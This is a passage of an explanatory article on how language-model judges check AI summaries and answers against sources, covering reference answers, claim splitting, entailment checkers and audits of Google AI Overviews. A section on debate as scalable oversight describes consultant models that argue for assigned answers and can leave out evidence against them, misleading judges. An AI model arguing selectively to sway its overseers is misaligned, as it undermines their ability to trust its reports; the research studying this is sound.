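The judges flagged 73–80% of the text in answers with no marked errors when they were not shown the passages, and still flagged a large share, 25–57%, when they were.

On news summaries, showing the judge the source mainly reduced false alarms. The FRANK dataset labels each sentence of model-written summaries as correct or faulty, and Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini on 632 of these sentences, about half of them faulty. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the faulty sentences and 80% of the correct ones, much like the suspicious judge in the calculation above. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones, so a flag was much better evidence of an error.

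The prompt encouraged the judge to find fault by listing the types of error to look for, and Kumar and colleagues counted a complaint if the judge made it in any of three runs. A judge asked simply whether a text is correct may instead approve nearly everything. Either way, the judge is poor at telling good text from bad.

### When a reference answer stands in for the source

Developers who have a reference summary may want to give it to the judge instead of the article, because it is shorter and takes less processing, and a person usually wrote it. Kumar and colleagues tried this on the FRANK sentences, and also tried giving the judge both texts.

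| What Gemini saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Showing the judge only the reference worked no better than showing it neither the reference nor the source. The Harwick summaries show why. Suppose the judge's only evidence is summary A, which says that the council voted to close the pool because it can't afford the repairs. Summary C says that swimmers will get free buses to Denby. A doesn't mention buses, so the judge reports an unsupported claim, although the article supports it. The judge can make the same mistake with any good summary that selects different facts from the reference.

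The reference also did harm when the judge had the article, which is more surprising because the article contained everything needed to clear the correct sentences. About 74% of the judge's flags were right with the article alone, but only 58% with both. Flagging every sentence would have given 51%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge compares the summary with the reference because this is easier. The two are similar in length and form, while checking against the article requires finding the relevant passage first. They didn't test this explanation. They repeated both conditions twice with fresh replies, and balanced accuracy moved by less than 0.01, but they used only one judge and one summarisation dataset.

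On questions with a single correct answer, seeing a reference answer helped the judge. In an exploratory test on 500 pairs of answers from HaluEval, balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the judge saw only the question and answer, 0.852 when it also saw the supporting passage, and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead of the passage. Showing the judge both the passage and the reference answer raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05 over the passage alone.

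Marking an answer against a reference is safe only when any different answer would be wrong, as when someone asks how many councillors voted to close the pool and the reference answer is "seven". If someone asks what happened at the meeting, an answer can differ from the reference in every detail and still be right.

Part of the gain on HaluEval also came from how the test was built. The correct answers repeated the reference, so the judge could approve them by matching words, and it wrongly flagged only 4% of them. A fairer comparison is the share of made-up answers it caught, which was 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage.

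### The wrong document

A judge can also receive the wrong source by accident, for example if a program attaches the passages from another question. Kumar and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth by swapping in passages of similar length from the same task. The judge found 76% of the marked errors, compared with 61% without any passages, but its false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It was flagging more overall, and some of the extra flags fell on real errors.

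With the right passages, the judge found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. A developer who measured only recall would therefore have trouble noticing that the program was attaching the wrong documents. Running the judge on a few answers known to be error-free would reveal the problem at once.

### How firm these results are

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak all work for one company, Hosho. They used public datasets, but offer their prompts and logs only on request.

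Some of the results depend on how Kumar and colleagues matched the judge's complaints to the errors that annotators had marked. They mostly used a small language model to decide whether a complaint such as "the second sentence overstates the cost" referred to a marked error. By that method, giving the judge the passages raised the share of RAGTruth errors it found from 65% to 91%. There was no gain under a stricter method, which looked only for overlap between the marked errors and the text the judge quoted, as the judge found 95% without the passages and 92% with them.

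The stricter method is flawed here because if a judge quotes most of an answer, the quoted text will overlap with the error even when the judge's complaint is about something else. But nobody read the matches to see which method was more accurate. A second language model agreed with over 90% of the RAGTruth matches and a noticeably smaller share of those for the news summaries. The LLM-AggreFact results avoid this problem because they compare a verdict directly with a human label, and they are the best evidence that the source matters. The news result also holds when the scoring method changes. An earlier run scored by overlap gave a balanced accuracy of 0.59 without the article and 0.79 with it.

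Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions, with numerical thresholds, before most of the runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The predictions that compared judges with and without the source mostly held, while those that tried to derive quantities from information theory mostly failed. The argument about missing information therefore explains why a gap should exist but has been little help in predicting its size. The team recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they were made. The team also ran some of the comparisons on RAGTruth and FRANK before writing the predictions.

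Supplying the source doesn't always help. It raised balanced accuracy from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on HaluEval's summaries of long documents, and both gains were small enough to be noise. A judge may fail to find the relevant lines in a long document. Elsewhere in the study, a judge shown about a tenth of the source kept nearly all of its recall.

### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

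When a question has a right answer, a judge without a reference can work out the answer itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested what happens when it can't. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a company should account for a two-year telephone lease, and provided worked answers. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 responses correct or incorrect.

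Five of the models then acted as judges. The experts had already marked each model's own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it had to pick the correct response from a pair with one right and one wrong.

| Judge | Judge knew the answer: no reference | Judge knew the answer: expert reference | Judge got it wrong: no reference | Judge got it wrong: expert reference |
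|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it had itself answered wrongly, and Phi-4 did slightly worse than chance on those questions. Giving the judges an expert's answer closed most of the gap. When the judges marked one response at a time, as a developer usually would, the pattern was similar, but agreement without a reference was even lower. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

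A popular shortcut is to have the judge write its own reference before it grades. In the paired test, this raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't. A judge that grades against its own wrong answer rewards responses that make the same mistake. The judges also wrongly approved their own incorrect responses more often than other models' incorrect responses.

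A bad reference from elsewhere does similar damage. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. They also tested references that people had deliberately made wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.21 with these altered references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with the experts' originals. The judges only occasionally noticed that a reference was wrong and overruled it.

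References that GPT-4o wrote and experts confirmed as correct gave a kappa of 0.61. An organisation that can't afford to have experts write reference answers may therefore do nearly as well by having them check answers written by a model.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same generosity in three languages. Judges without a reference answer tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of verdicts in the most extreme settings, and a comparison with human labels on a subset of the answers suggested that most of the changes were corrections. They advise developers to test a judge on a sample with reference answers before trusting it without them.

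The judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, and current models can answer many questions that GPT-4o could not. Using a current model as the judge therefore leaves fewer questions that the judge can't answer correctly itself. It doesn't help with the questions developers most want to test, which tend to be those that the best models still get wrong.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

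A document is useful to a judge only if it contains the evidence. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested this with questions about perovskite solar cells. A typical question asks for a median across a group of published cells. A program computed the correct answers to all 755 questions from a database of 45,441 cells. Six systems attempted every question, and about 20% of their 4,530 answers were correct.

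Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer judge than those in *No Free Labels*, graded the answers in three conditions.

| What Opus 5.5 saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.557 |
| Also the retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.576 |
| Also the computed answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.982 |

Giving the judge the retrieved material made almost no difference, because it usually consisted of at most eight passages, which can't establish a median across hundreds of papers. A developer who includes "the retrieved context" in every prompt may also be giving the judge a source that can't settle the question, without realising it.

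Opus 5.5 did fairly well with only the question and answer. Its error rates give a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with less than 0.6 for the judges in the LLM-AggreFact test. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the result suggests that 0.6 may not be the limit for judges that aren't shown the source. A model that knows the field may be able to recognize many wrong answers about solar cells without it.

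That ability was uneven. On questions about a comparison between two materials or a trend over several years, the judge's agreement with the computed answers was close to chance. It also accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the one system that could query the database, while Han and colleagues found that it accepted only 6–11% of those from the systems that relied on retrieved text. Showing the judge the database queries and their results helped it spot some faulty queries, such as one that computed a mean when the question required a median, but it still accepted 26% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database.

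Two smaller open models did much worse. Qwen3-14B accepted 46% of wrong answers when given only the question and answer, and Qwen3-8B accepted 58%. Both ranked a system that retrieved nothing as the best of the six, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct.

Overall accuracy figures can hide these mistakes. With the retrieved material, Opus 5.5 judged 20.8% of the answers to be correct, and the true figure was 20.4%. The totals were close because it wrongly accepted about 320 answers and wrongly rejected about 310, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

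### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Sometimes a judge can't read the source because it is confidential, too long, or too difficult to follow. Researchers have studied a version of this problem as a model of how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them.

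In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates on questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Each question had one right answer and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Over three rounds, the debaters argued and quoted from the story, while a program marked the quotations that matched the text. For comparison, they also tried "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks it questions.

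| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

With no help, the model judges performed at chance, as the argument about missing information predicts for a story they don't know. Debate is consistent with that argument because the quotations show the judge parts of the source. It matters who chooses the quotations, since a lone consultant can leave out every passage that counts against its answer, while an opposing debater has a reason to find and quote those passages. When Khan and colleagues selected the arguments most likely to persuade, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

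Model judges that could read the whole story were right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered much of the missing information but not all of it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared four judges on three sets of questions about articles. All four did best when given the article. Debate beat judging without the article for three of them but did not help the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the source is therefore the better option when it is available.

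In both studies, the researchers told the models which answers to defend. Kenton and colleagues also let a consultant argue for the answer it believed, which is closer to how people use AI systems. The consultant was right on 88% of the questions about articles, and the judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. Debate exposed many more of the wrong answers, but it also made judges doubt some of the right ones. The judges were more accurate overall with the consultant on these questions, though an organisation mainly worried about the rare confident error might still prefer debate.

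The benefit of debate was much less clear when the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On questions in maths, logic and general knowledge, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than when it answered alone.

Debate still gives mixed results when more recent models are the judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Neither side had a private document to quote from. Human judges, about half of whom started with a mistaken view, improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after reading a debate, while a single consultant didn't help them. When the model judges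 weren't given a prior view to hold, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance.

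## Checking each claim against the source

A judge with the source still has to compare every statement in a summary with the right part of it, and a single verdict on the whole summary doesn't reveal whether it did. Many checkers therefore take one claim at a time. Consider a new summary of the Harwick article:

> (1) Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street pool because it cannot afford £2.1 million of roof repairs. (2) The decision passed by three votes, and about 300 residents protested against it. (3) The council will run free buses to Denby until 2030. (4) It also plans to sell the site for housing.

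The checker splits the summary into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. It then finds the sentences in the article that are relevant to each claim and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it.

| Claim | Article sentences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street pool. | 1 | Supported |
| The council is closing the Mill Street pool because it cannot afford £2.1 million of roof repairs. | 1, 2 | Supported |
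| The decision to close the pool passed by three votes. | 1 | Supported |
| About 300 residents protested against the closure. | 1, 3 | Supported |
| The council will run free buses to Denby. | 4 | Supported |
| The free buses to Denby will run until 2030. | 4 | Contradicted |
| The council plans to sell the Mill Street site for housing. | None | Not mentioned |

The article supports five of the seven claims, for a score of 0.71. The individual verdicts would be more useful to an editor, because they show that 2030 should be 2028 and that someone needs to find a source for the claim about the housing sale or delete it.

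### Claims lost or invented in splitting

If the splitter drops a claim, that claim goes unchecked. If it had reduced sentence 3 to "The council will run free buses to Denby", the checker would have missed the wrong year. The splitter can also produce a claim that the summary never made, which the checker then marks as an error in the summary.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) measured both problems in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. They ran four splitting methods, including their own, Claimify, on answers that Microsoft's Copilot had written to a wide range of questions. All four methods used GPT-4o. They then used a language model to judge whether each answer supported the claims taken from it, and how many of the answer's checkable details the claims covered.

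| Method | Claims produced | Claims the answer supports | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore's claims were nearly always accurate, but they left out almost half of what a checker should have looked at. DnD covered the most, but about one in nine of its claims misstated the answer. A team that reports an error rate without checking its splitter can't tell how many of the errors the splitter caused.

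Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. A summary might say "The council voted to close the pool because 300 residents protested" when the protest was not the reason for the vote. If the splitter turns this into "The council voted to close the pool" and "300 residents protested", both claims are true and the checker misses the mistake. The checker will catch it only if the splitter keeps the "because" in a claim.

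### Putting the context back

Sentence 4 of the summary begins with "It", and a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell what "It" refers to. Replacing a pronoun is fairly easy. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a program that detects when a name from the original sentence is missing from a claim and puts the name back, so that "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" becomes a claim about Albert Einstein.

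A claim that names its subject may still need more context before it can be checked. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith argues for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but a checker that searches the web may find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare and call the claim false. By contrast, a claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount needs no more detail, because only one court fits.

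They therefore propose judging a claim by whether extra context would change the verdict. They wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched the web separately for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. These differed for roughly one claim in eight with every splitting method. The problem is probably smaller when a checker works from a fixed source, because it won't pick up what Smith said elsewhere.

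Adding context to a claim works against the purpose of splitting, because a claim with all its context contains several facts again. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) keeps the original claims. Its checker finds evidence for the separate parts of a claim, then scores that evidence against the full claim.

### Finding the evidence

When the source is long, a checker usually searches for the passages most similar to the claim, but one passage may not be enough to check it. Even in the Harwick article, the sentence about roof repairs mentions only "the pool", and the sentence before it identifies the pool.

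*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives a harder example, from an interview about airlines. The summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. To catch this error, a checker has to combine remarks by two speakers and consider weather and labour separately.

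A passage can also support a claim that the next passage contradicts. Suppose the Harwick article had continued: "Protesters said the council would sell the site for housing. The council denied this." A checker that retrieved only the first sentence might accept the claim that the council would sell the site.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested how much the match between claims and evidence matters. They split 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news events into 1,169 smaller claims, and had annotators mark the news sentences that settled each one. An open model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether the original rumours were true or false, excluding those the news had not resolved. The table gives its average F1 for true and false rumours.

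| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Smaller claims with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Smaller claims with correct verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Smaller claims without verdicts, matched evidence for each | 0.549 |

Splitting a claim into smaller ones produced a clear gain only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence and a correct verdict that people had already supplied. Those verdicts reveal much of the answer, so 0.627 is an upper limit on what to expect without them. On a larger collection of fact-checks, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 when the model got no verdicts and the same evidence for every smaller claim.

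These rumours are messier than most summaries, and the model had to judge whether they were true overall. Still, the results give reason not to assume that splitting a text into claims makes a checker more accurate. A more certain benefit is that a person can see which claim failed.

### Inference or invention

Two claims in the summary are inferred from the article. The first, that the decision "passed by three votes", follows by arithmetic from the reported vote of 7 to 4. The second is what the residents were protesting against. The article mentions only that they protested outside the meeting, so the inference is very likely right, but they could have been protesting against something else.

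Whether a checker accepts such inferences depends on its instructions. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used for their sentence-by-sentence checks instructs the judge to accept only what the source directly supports or "trivially" entails, to count unsupported inferences as unfaithful, and to reject a sentence when in doubt. A judge following it would probably accept the three votes and might reject the protest, which would lower the Harwick score from 5/7 to 4/7. A less careful judge might reject both the votes and the protest.

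A strict rule against inferences makes sense for a medical record, where a plausible guess can do harm, but it would penalise ordinary good writing in a news summary. Either way, reporting inferences as "hallucinations" will make readers think the model made things up.

Many checkers merge "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into one "unsupported" verdict. Tang and colleagues did so because contradictions were rare in their data. This simplifies scoring but hides a difference that matters to editors, who can use the source to correct a contradicted date but not an invented housing sale.

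### Turning verdicts into a score

The commonest score is the share of claims that the source supports. *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) popularised it for long answers such as biographies, with a definition that fits on one line:

score = supported claims / all claims in the text

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open version of the method, lists three assumptions behind this formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The protest claim violates the first assumption. Under the second, the invented housing sale counts the same as a wrong weekday.

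The score also depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites an average of 20.2 claims per biography with one splitting method and 32.9 with another. It also gives the example of a sentence saying that an athlete won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 0 out of 1 when kept whole and 2 out of 3 when split into the medal, the event and the year. Scores from different splitters are therefore not comparable, even on the same text.

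A text can also get a perfect score by saying very little. Deleting sentences 3 and 4 would raise the Harwick summary's score from 0.71 to 1, but readers would no longer learn about the buses. Finding what a summary leaves out requires a separate check.

Some systems ask a model to combine the verdicts on the smaller claims instead of counting them, so mistakes in those verdicts carry through to the final one. When Akhter and colleagues replaced the correct verdicts with Qwen's, F1 on the full rumours fell from 0.627 to 0.596 with matched evidence. With all the evidence repeated for every claim, it fell to 0.434, below the 0.564 for not splitting the rumours at all. With matched evidence, F1 averaged 0.584 with a weaker checker that answered "unverified" 35% of the time. That was almost as good as with Qwen, though the weaker checker's results varied widely between runs. They conclude that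 a checker should abstain when unsure rather than pass on a confident mistake.

### From entailment scores to small fact-checkers

Researchers were checking text against a source before language-model judges existed. They first tried entailment models, which are small models trained only to classify a passage as supporting a statement, contradicting it or doing neither. Early attempts to use these models on summaries did barely better than guessing.

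Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced much of the problem to length. Entailment models had learned from pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole documents. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document supported a three-sentence summary, although the last summary sentence had no support at all. SummaC instead compares every document sentence with every summary sentence:

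| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Best match** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simple version of SummaC takes the best match for each summary sentence and averages them, which gives 0.67 here. The low score of 0.04 identifies the unsupported sentence. A second version learns to use all the numbers in a column, because a single chance match can distort the first version's score. This second version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% over six datasets, about five points better than earlier methods.

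A method that compares single sentences has trouble recognising a supported claim when the evidence is spread over two sentences. Language models can read several passages together, but checking with them used to be expensive. Tang and colleagues calculated that a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 claims. Checking each claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 model calls.

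Tang and colleagues built MiniCheck to address both problems. They had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together, then build documents with and without one sentence of each pair. A small model trained on these examples has to combine evidence to label them correctly. The best version, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact at 1/400 of the cost. It checked whole sentences, and they found no need to split these into smaller claims.

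*Faithful by Design* (2026) still uses the older approach, scoring 1,800 summaries of clinical trials one sentence at a time with a small entailment model. But it compares each sentence with the full trial record, and Laban and colleagues had found that entailment models often fail on long documents.

### Conversations and code

Two systems from 2026 adapt the procedure to sources that are harder to search than a news article. *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) checks summaries of telephone conversations. GPT-4o extracts the facts from a summary, and an entailment model compares each fact with the conversation in five-line chunks. A fact passes if any chunk supports it with a probability above 0.9. The output lists which facts passed and which failed, so a user can check the failures without reading the whole transcript.

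The entailment model accepts too many unsupported statements. Sung and colleagues tested it on statements that people had already checked against conversations. When it could search the whole conversation, it accepted 92.2% of the supported statements but rejected only 39.7% of the unsupported ones. When people had picked out the relevant lines for it, it rejected 63.6% of the unsupported ones. A longer conversation has more lines that a false statement could match by accident.

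Some of the model's mistakes come from the way people talk. In one conversation, a speaker says of someone else that "he plays on Murphy Brown", a television comedy, and the model accepts the claim that the speaker plays on the show. In another, it mistakes a hypothetical situation for a real event.

At a threshold of 0.98, the checker rejected more of the unsupported statements (61.4%) but accepted fewer of the supported ones (85.0%). Sung and colleagues kept 0.9 because they cared more about recognising supported facts. They report faithfulness scores above 90% even for summaries of badly transcribed conversations, and explain that GPT-4o writes vaguer summaries when the transcript is poor. A checker that accepts most unsupported statements could also produce such scores. However, the test statements may have been harder to judge than typical summary facts, since annotators often disagreed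 about them.

When the source is computer code, the evidence for a claim often lies outside the code being summarised. A function may call another function in a different file, and a summary of the first will describe what the second does. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program to trace these links and fetch the related code before a judge reads the summary. The judge checks every sentence for four kinds of error: wrong names, wrong data types, wrong descriptions of what the code does, and irrelevant or invented context. The score is the share of these checks that the summary passes, so a five-sentence summary with one wrong data type gets 19/20, or 0.95.

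Fetching the related code raised ReFEree's average correlation with human ratings from 0.404 to 0.459 for Python and from 0.438 to 0.480 for Java. FActScore's correlations were 0.391 and 0.355. The comparison with FActScore favours ReFEree because Bae and colleagues had ChatGPT plant errors in the test summaries using the same patterns that ReFEree's four checks look for. The gain from the extra code is more convincing because the checks were identical with and without it.

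### Entailment models against language-model judges

Kumar and colleagues compared the two kinds of checker on 390 RAGTruth answers. Their entailment model was part of a program that linked each claim to sentences in the passages and looked for patterns of support and conflict. The program found 92.7% of the marked errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same passages, found 91.5%. The program also raised fewer false alarms, with 5.6 per error-free answer compared with 7.5 for Gemini.

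The program around the entailment model accounted for much of this. When Kumar and colleagues used the same model simply to compare claims and passages in pairs, it found only 64% of the errors. It gave claims with a marked error a median probability of support of 0.986, almost as high as the 0.995 for claims in error-free answers.

The program failed on summaries. Kumar and colleagues tested it on 200 pairs from HaluEval, each with a correct summary and a made-up one. It flagged 96% of the made-up summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. Good summaries rephrase and condense the source, and the entailment model classified rephrased statements as unsupported.

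A small model such as MiniCheck can learn to handle this. Its published score on LLM-AggreFact is 0.750, compared with 0.621 for the entailment program, and is not far below the scores of the language-model judges that saw the document. The comparison with MiniCheck is rough because Kumar and colleagues used only a sample of the benchmark.

Checkers that are cheap to run have improved since. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models that return a verdict and a probability but no text. They gave the models 2,675 RAGTruth answers, 943 of which contained errors, along with the sources, and asked for one verdict on each whole answer.

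| | Perplexity Decider | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Faulty answers missed | 31.5% | 5.9% |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged | 3.2% | 28.8% |
| Cost of all verdicts | $0.09 | $10.97 |

The two models have the same score but suit different jobs. About nine in ten of the cheap model's flags were right, compared with fewer than two in three of GPT-6 Sol's, so the cheap model would waste little of an editor's time. But it would miss almost 300 faulty answers, while GPT-6 Sol would miss about 55.

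### How much of the source to show

Long sources cost money to process, so developers often show a judge only the passages that seem relevant. Kumar and colleagues used 166 RAGTruth answers to test several ways of presenting those passages.

| What the judge received | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
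| The whole source with numbered sentences, and a citation required for each complaint | about 92% | 2.88 |
| The entailment program's links between claims and evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | about 18 |

When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its recall. It raised slightly more false alarms, enough to miss the target they had set in advance. When they instead removed those sentences from the source, false alarms nearly tripled, because the judge could no longer find support for correct claims.

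Requiring a citation cut false alarms by about 14% and lowered recall by only half a percentage point. The prompt in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) goes further and requires the judge to quote and number the source sentences behind every verdict, including favourable ones. If the source contains nothing relevant, the judge has to give the closest sentence, so a person can see how weak the match is.

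Telling the judge exactly what counts as an error reduced false alarms even more, by an average of 3.6 per error-free answer, but it didn't help the judge find more errors. Mixing the right passages with two to ten unrelated documents lowered recall by only two to five percentage points.

These results come from answers to questions, where the evidence for a claim is usually in one place, whereas a summary sentence may condense several paragraphs. Selecting evidence for the judge didn't help on HaluEval's summaries, where balanced accuracy went from 0.692 to 0.680. Asking the judge to first restate the source in its own words lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly accurate. Kumar and colleagues ran each of these tests only once, with one judge, so the small differences need to be replicated.

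### When the source contradicts what the judge believes

A faithfulness check asks the judge to go by the source even when it believes the source is wrong.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges can grade by the text they are given, using short factual questions and reference answers instead of sources. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and told the judge to grade by it. For example, the correct answer to one question was the footballer Gianluigi Buffon, and they changed the reference to "Paris". The judge should then accept "Paris" and reject "Buffon".

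Lee and colleagues ran 13 judges on four sets of questions. In half of the tests, the wrong reference was the same type as the right one (for example, both were people), and in the other half it was a different type. The table shows how far accuracy fell for five of the judges.

| Judge | Smallest drop (percentage points) | Largest drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5 | 61.6 |
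| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.0 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 1.9 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 | 12.2 |

The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the wrong reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the wrong answer that the judge itself would have given, so the judges were able to follow the instructions in those cases. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to have weaker beliefs.

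Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop, but only to between 18 and 37 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason before answering made the drop larger in seven of the eight tests, because its reasoning tended to revert to its prior knowledge. Yet the version of Qwen3 trained to reason did far better than the ordinary version, and GPT-5 did better still. The problem has therefore shrunk in newer models, although Lee and colleagues describe it as a fundamental limitation.

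Krumdick and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their judges usually followed a wrong reference. Many of the questions they used were specialised finance questions, for which the judges may not have strongly favoured any answer. Some of the replacements in the newer study were also absurd, such as "Paris" as the name of a goalkeeper, and it is reasonable for a judge to reject those.

Lee and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to summaries. A full article gives a judge more reason to accept an unfamiliar fact than a one-word reference does. If the problem carries over, it should be rare for local news and worse for sources that contradict something widely known, such as a novel set in an alternate history or a paper that overturns a textbook result. A developer can test for it by changing a famous fact in both a source and its summary, then checking whether the judge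 still accepts the summary.

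## What source checks have found in AI summaries

Google's AI Overviews are probably the most widely read AI summaries. They are short answers that a Gemini model writes above the search results, with links to web pages as sources. Google says they have an audience of more than two billion people. Two audits in 2026 checked whether the linked pages support the claims in these overviews. One found 11% of claims unsupported, and the other found 33%.

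### Trending searches and whole pages

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 Google searches that were trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. About half were on sport. Google showed an AI overview for 7,583 of the 55,393 searches (13.7%). A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into claims, compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited, and gave it one of five labels.

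| Label | What the cited pages do | Example of a claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | State the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*. | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Disagree with each other | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page has 2023). | 1,367 | 1.4% |
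| Incorrect | Contradict it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a flyby). | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Do not address it | Coachella tickets are available on AXS. | 6,840 | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted the last three labels as unsupported, which gives 10,816 claims, or 11.0%. Their standard for support was fairly lenient. For example, they counted the 10:30 p.m. time for the Oscars as supported, although the page that gave it was about the previous year's ceremony. If they had also counted the vague claims as unsupported, the rate would have been 15.4%.

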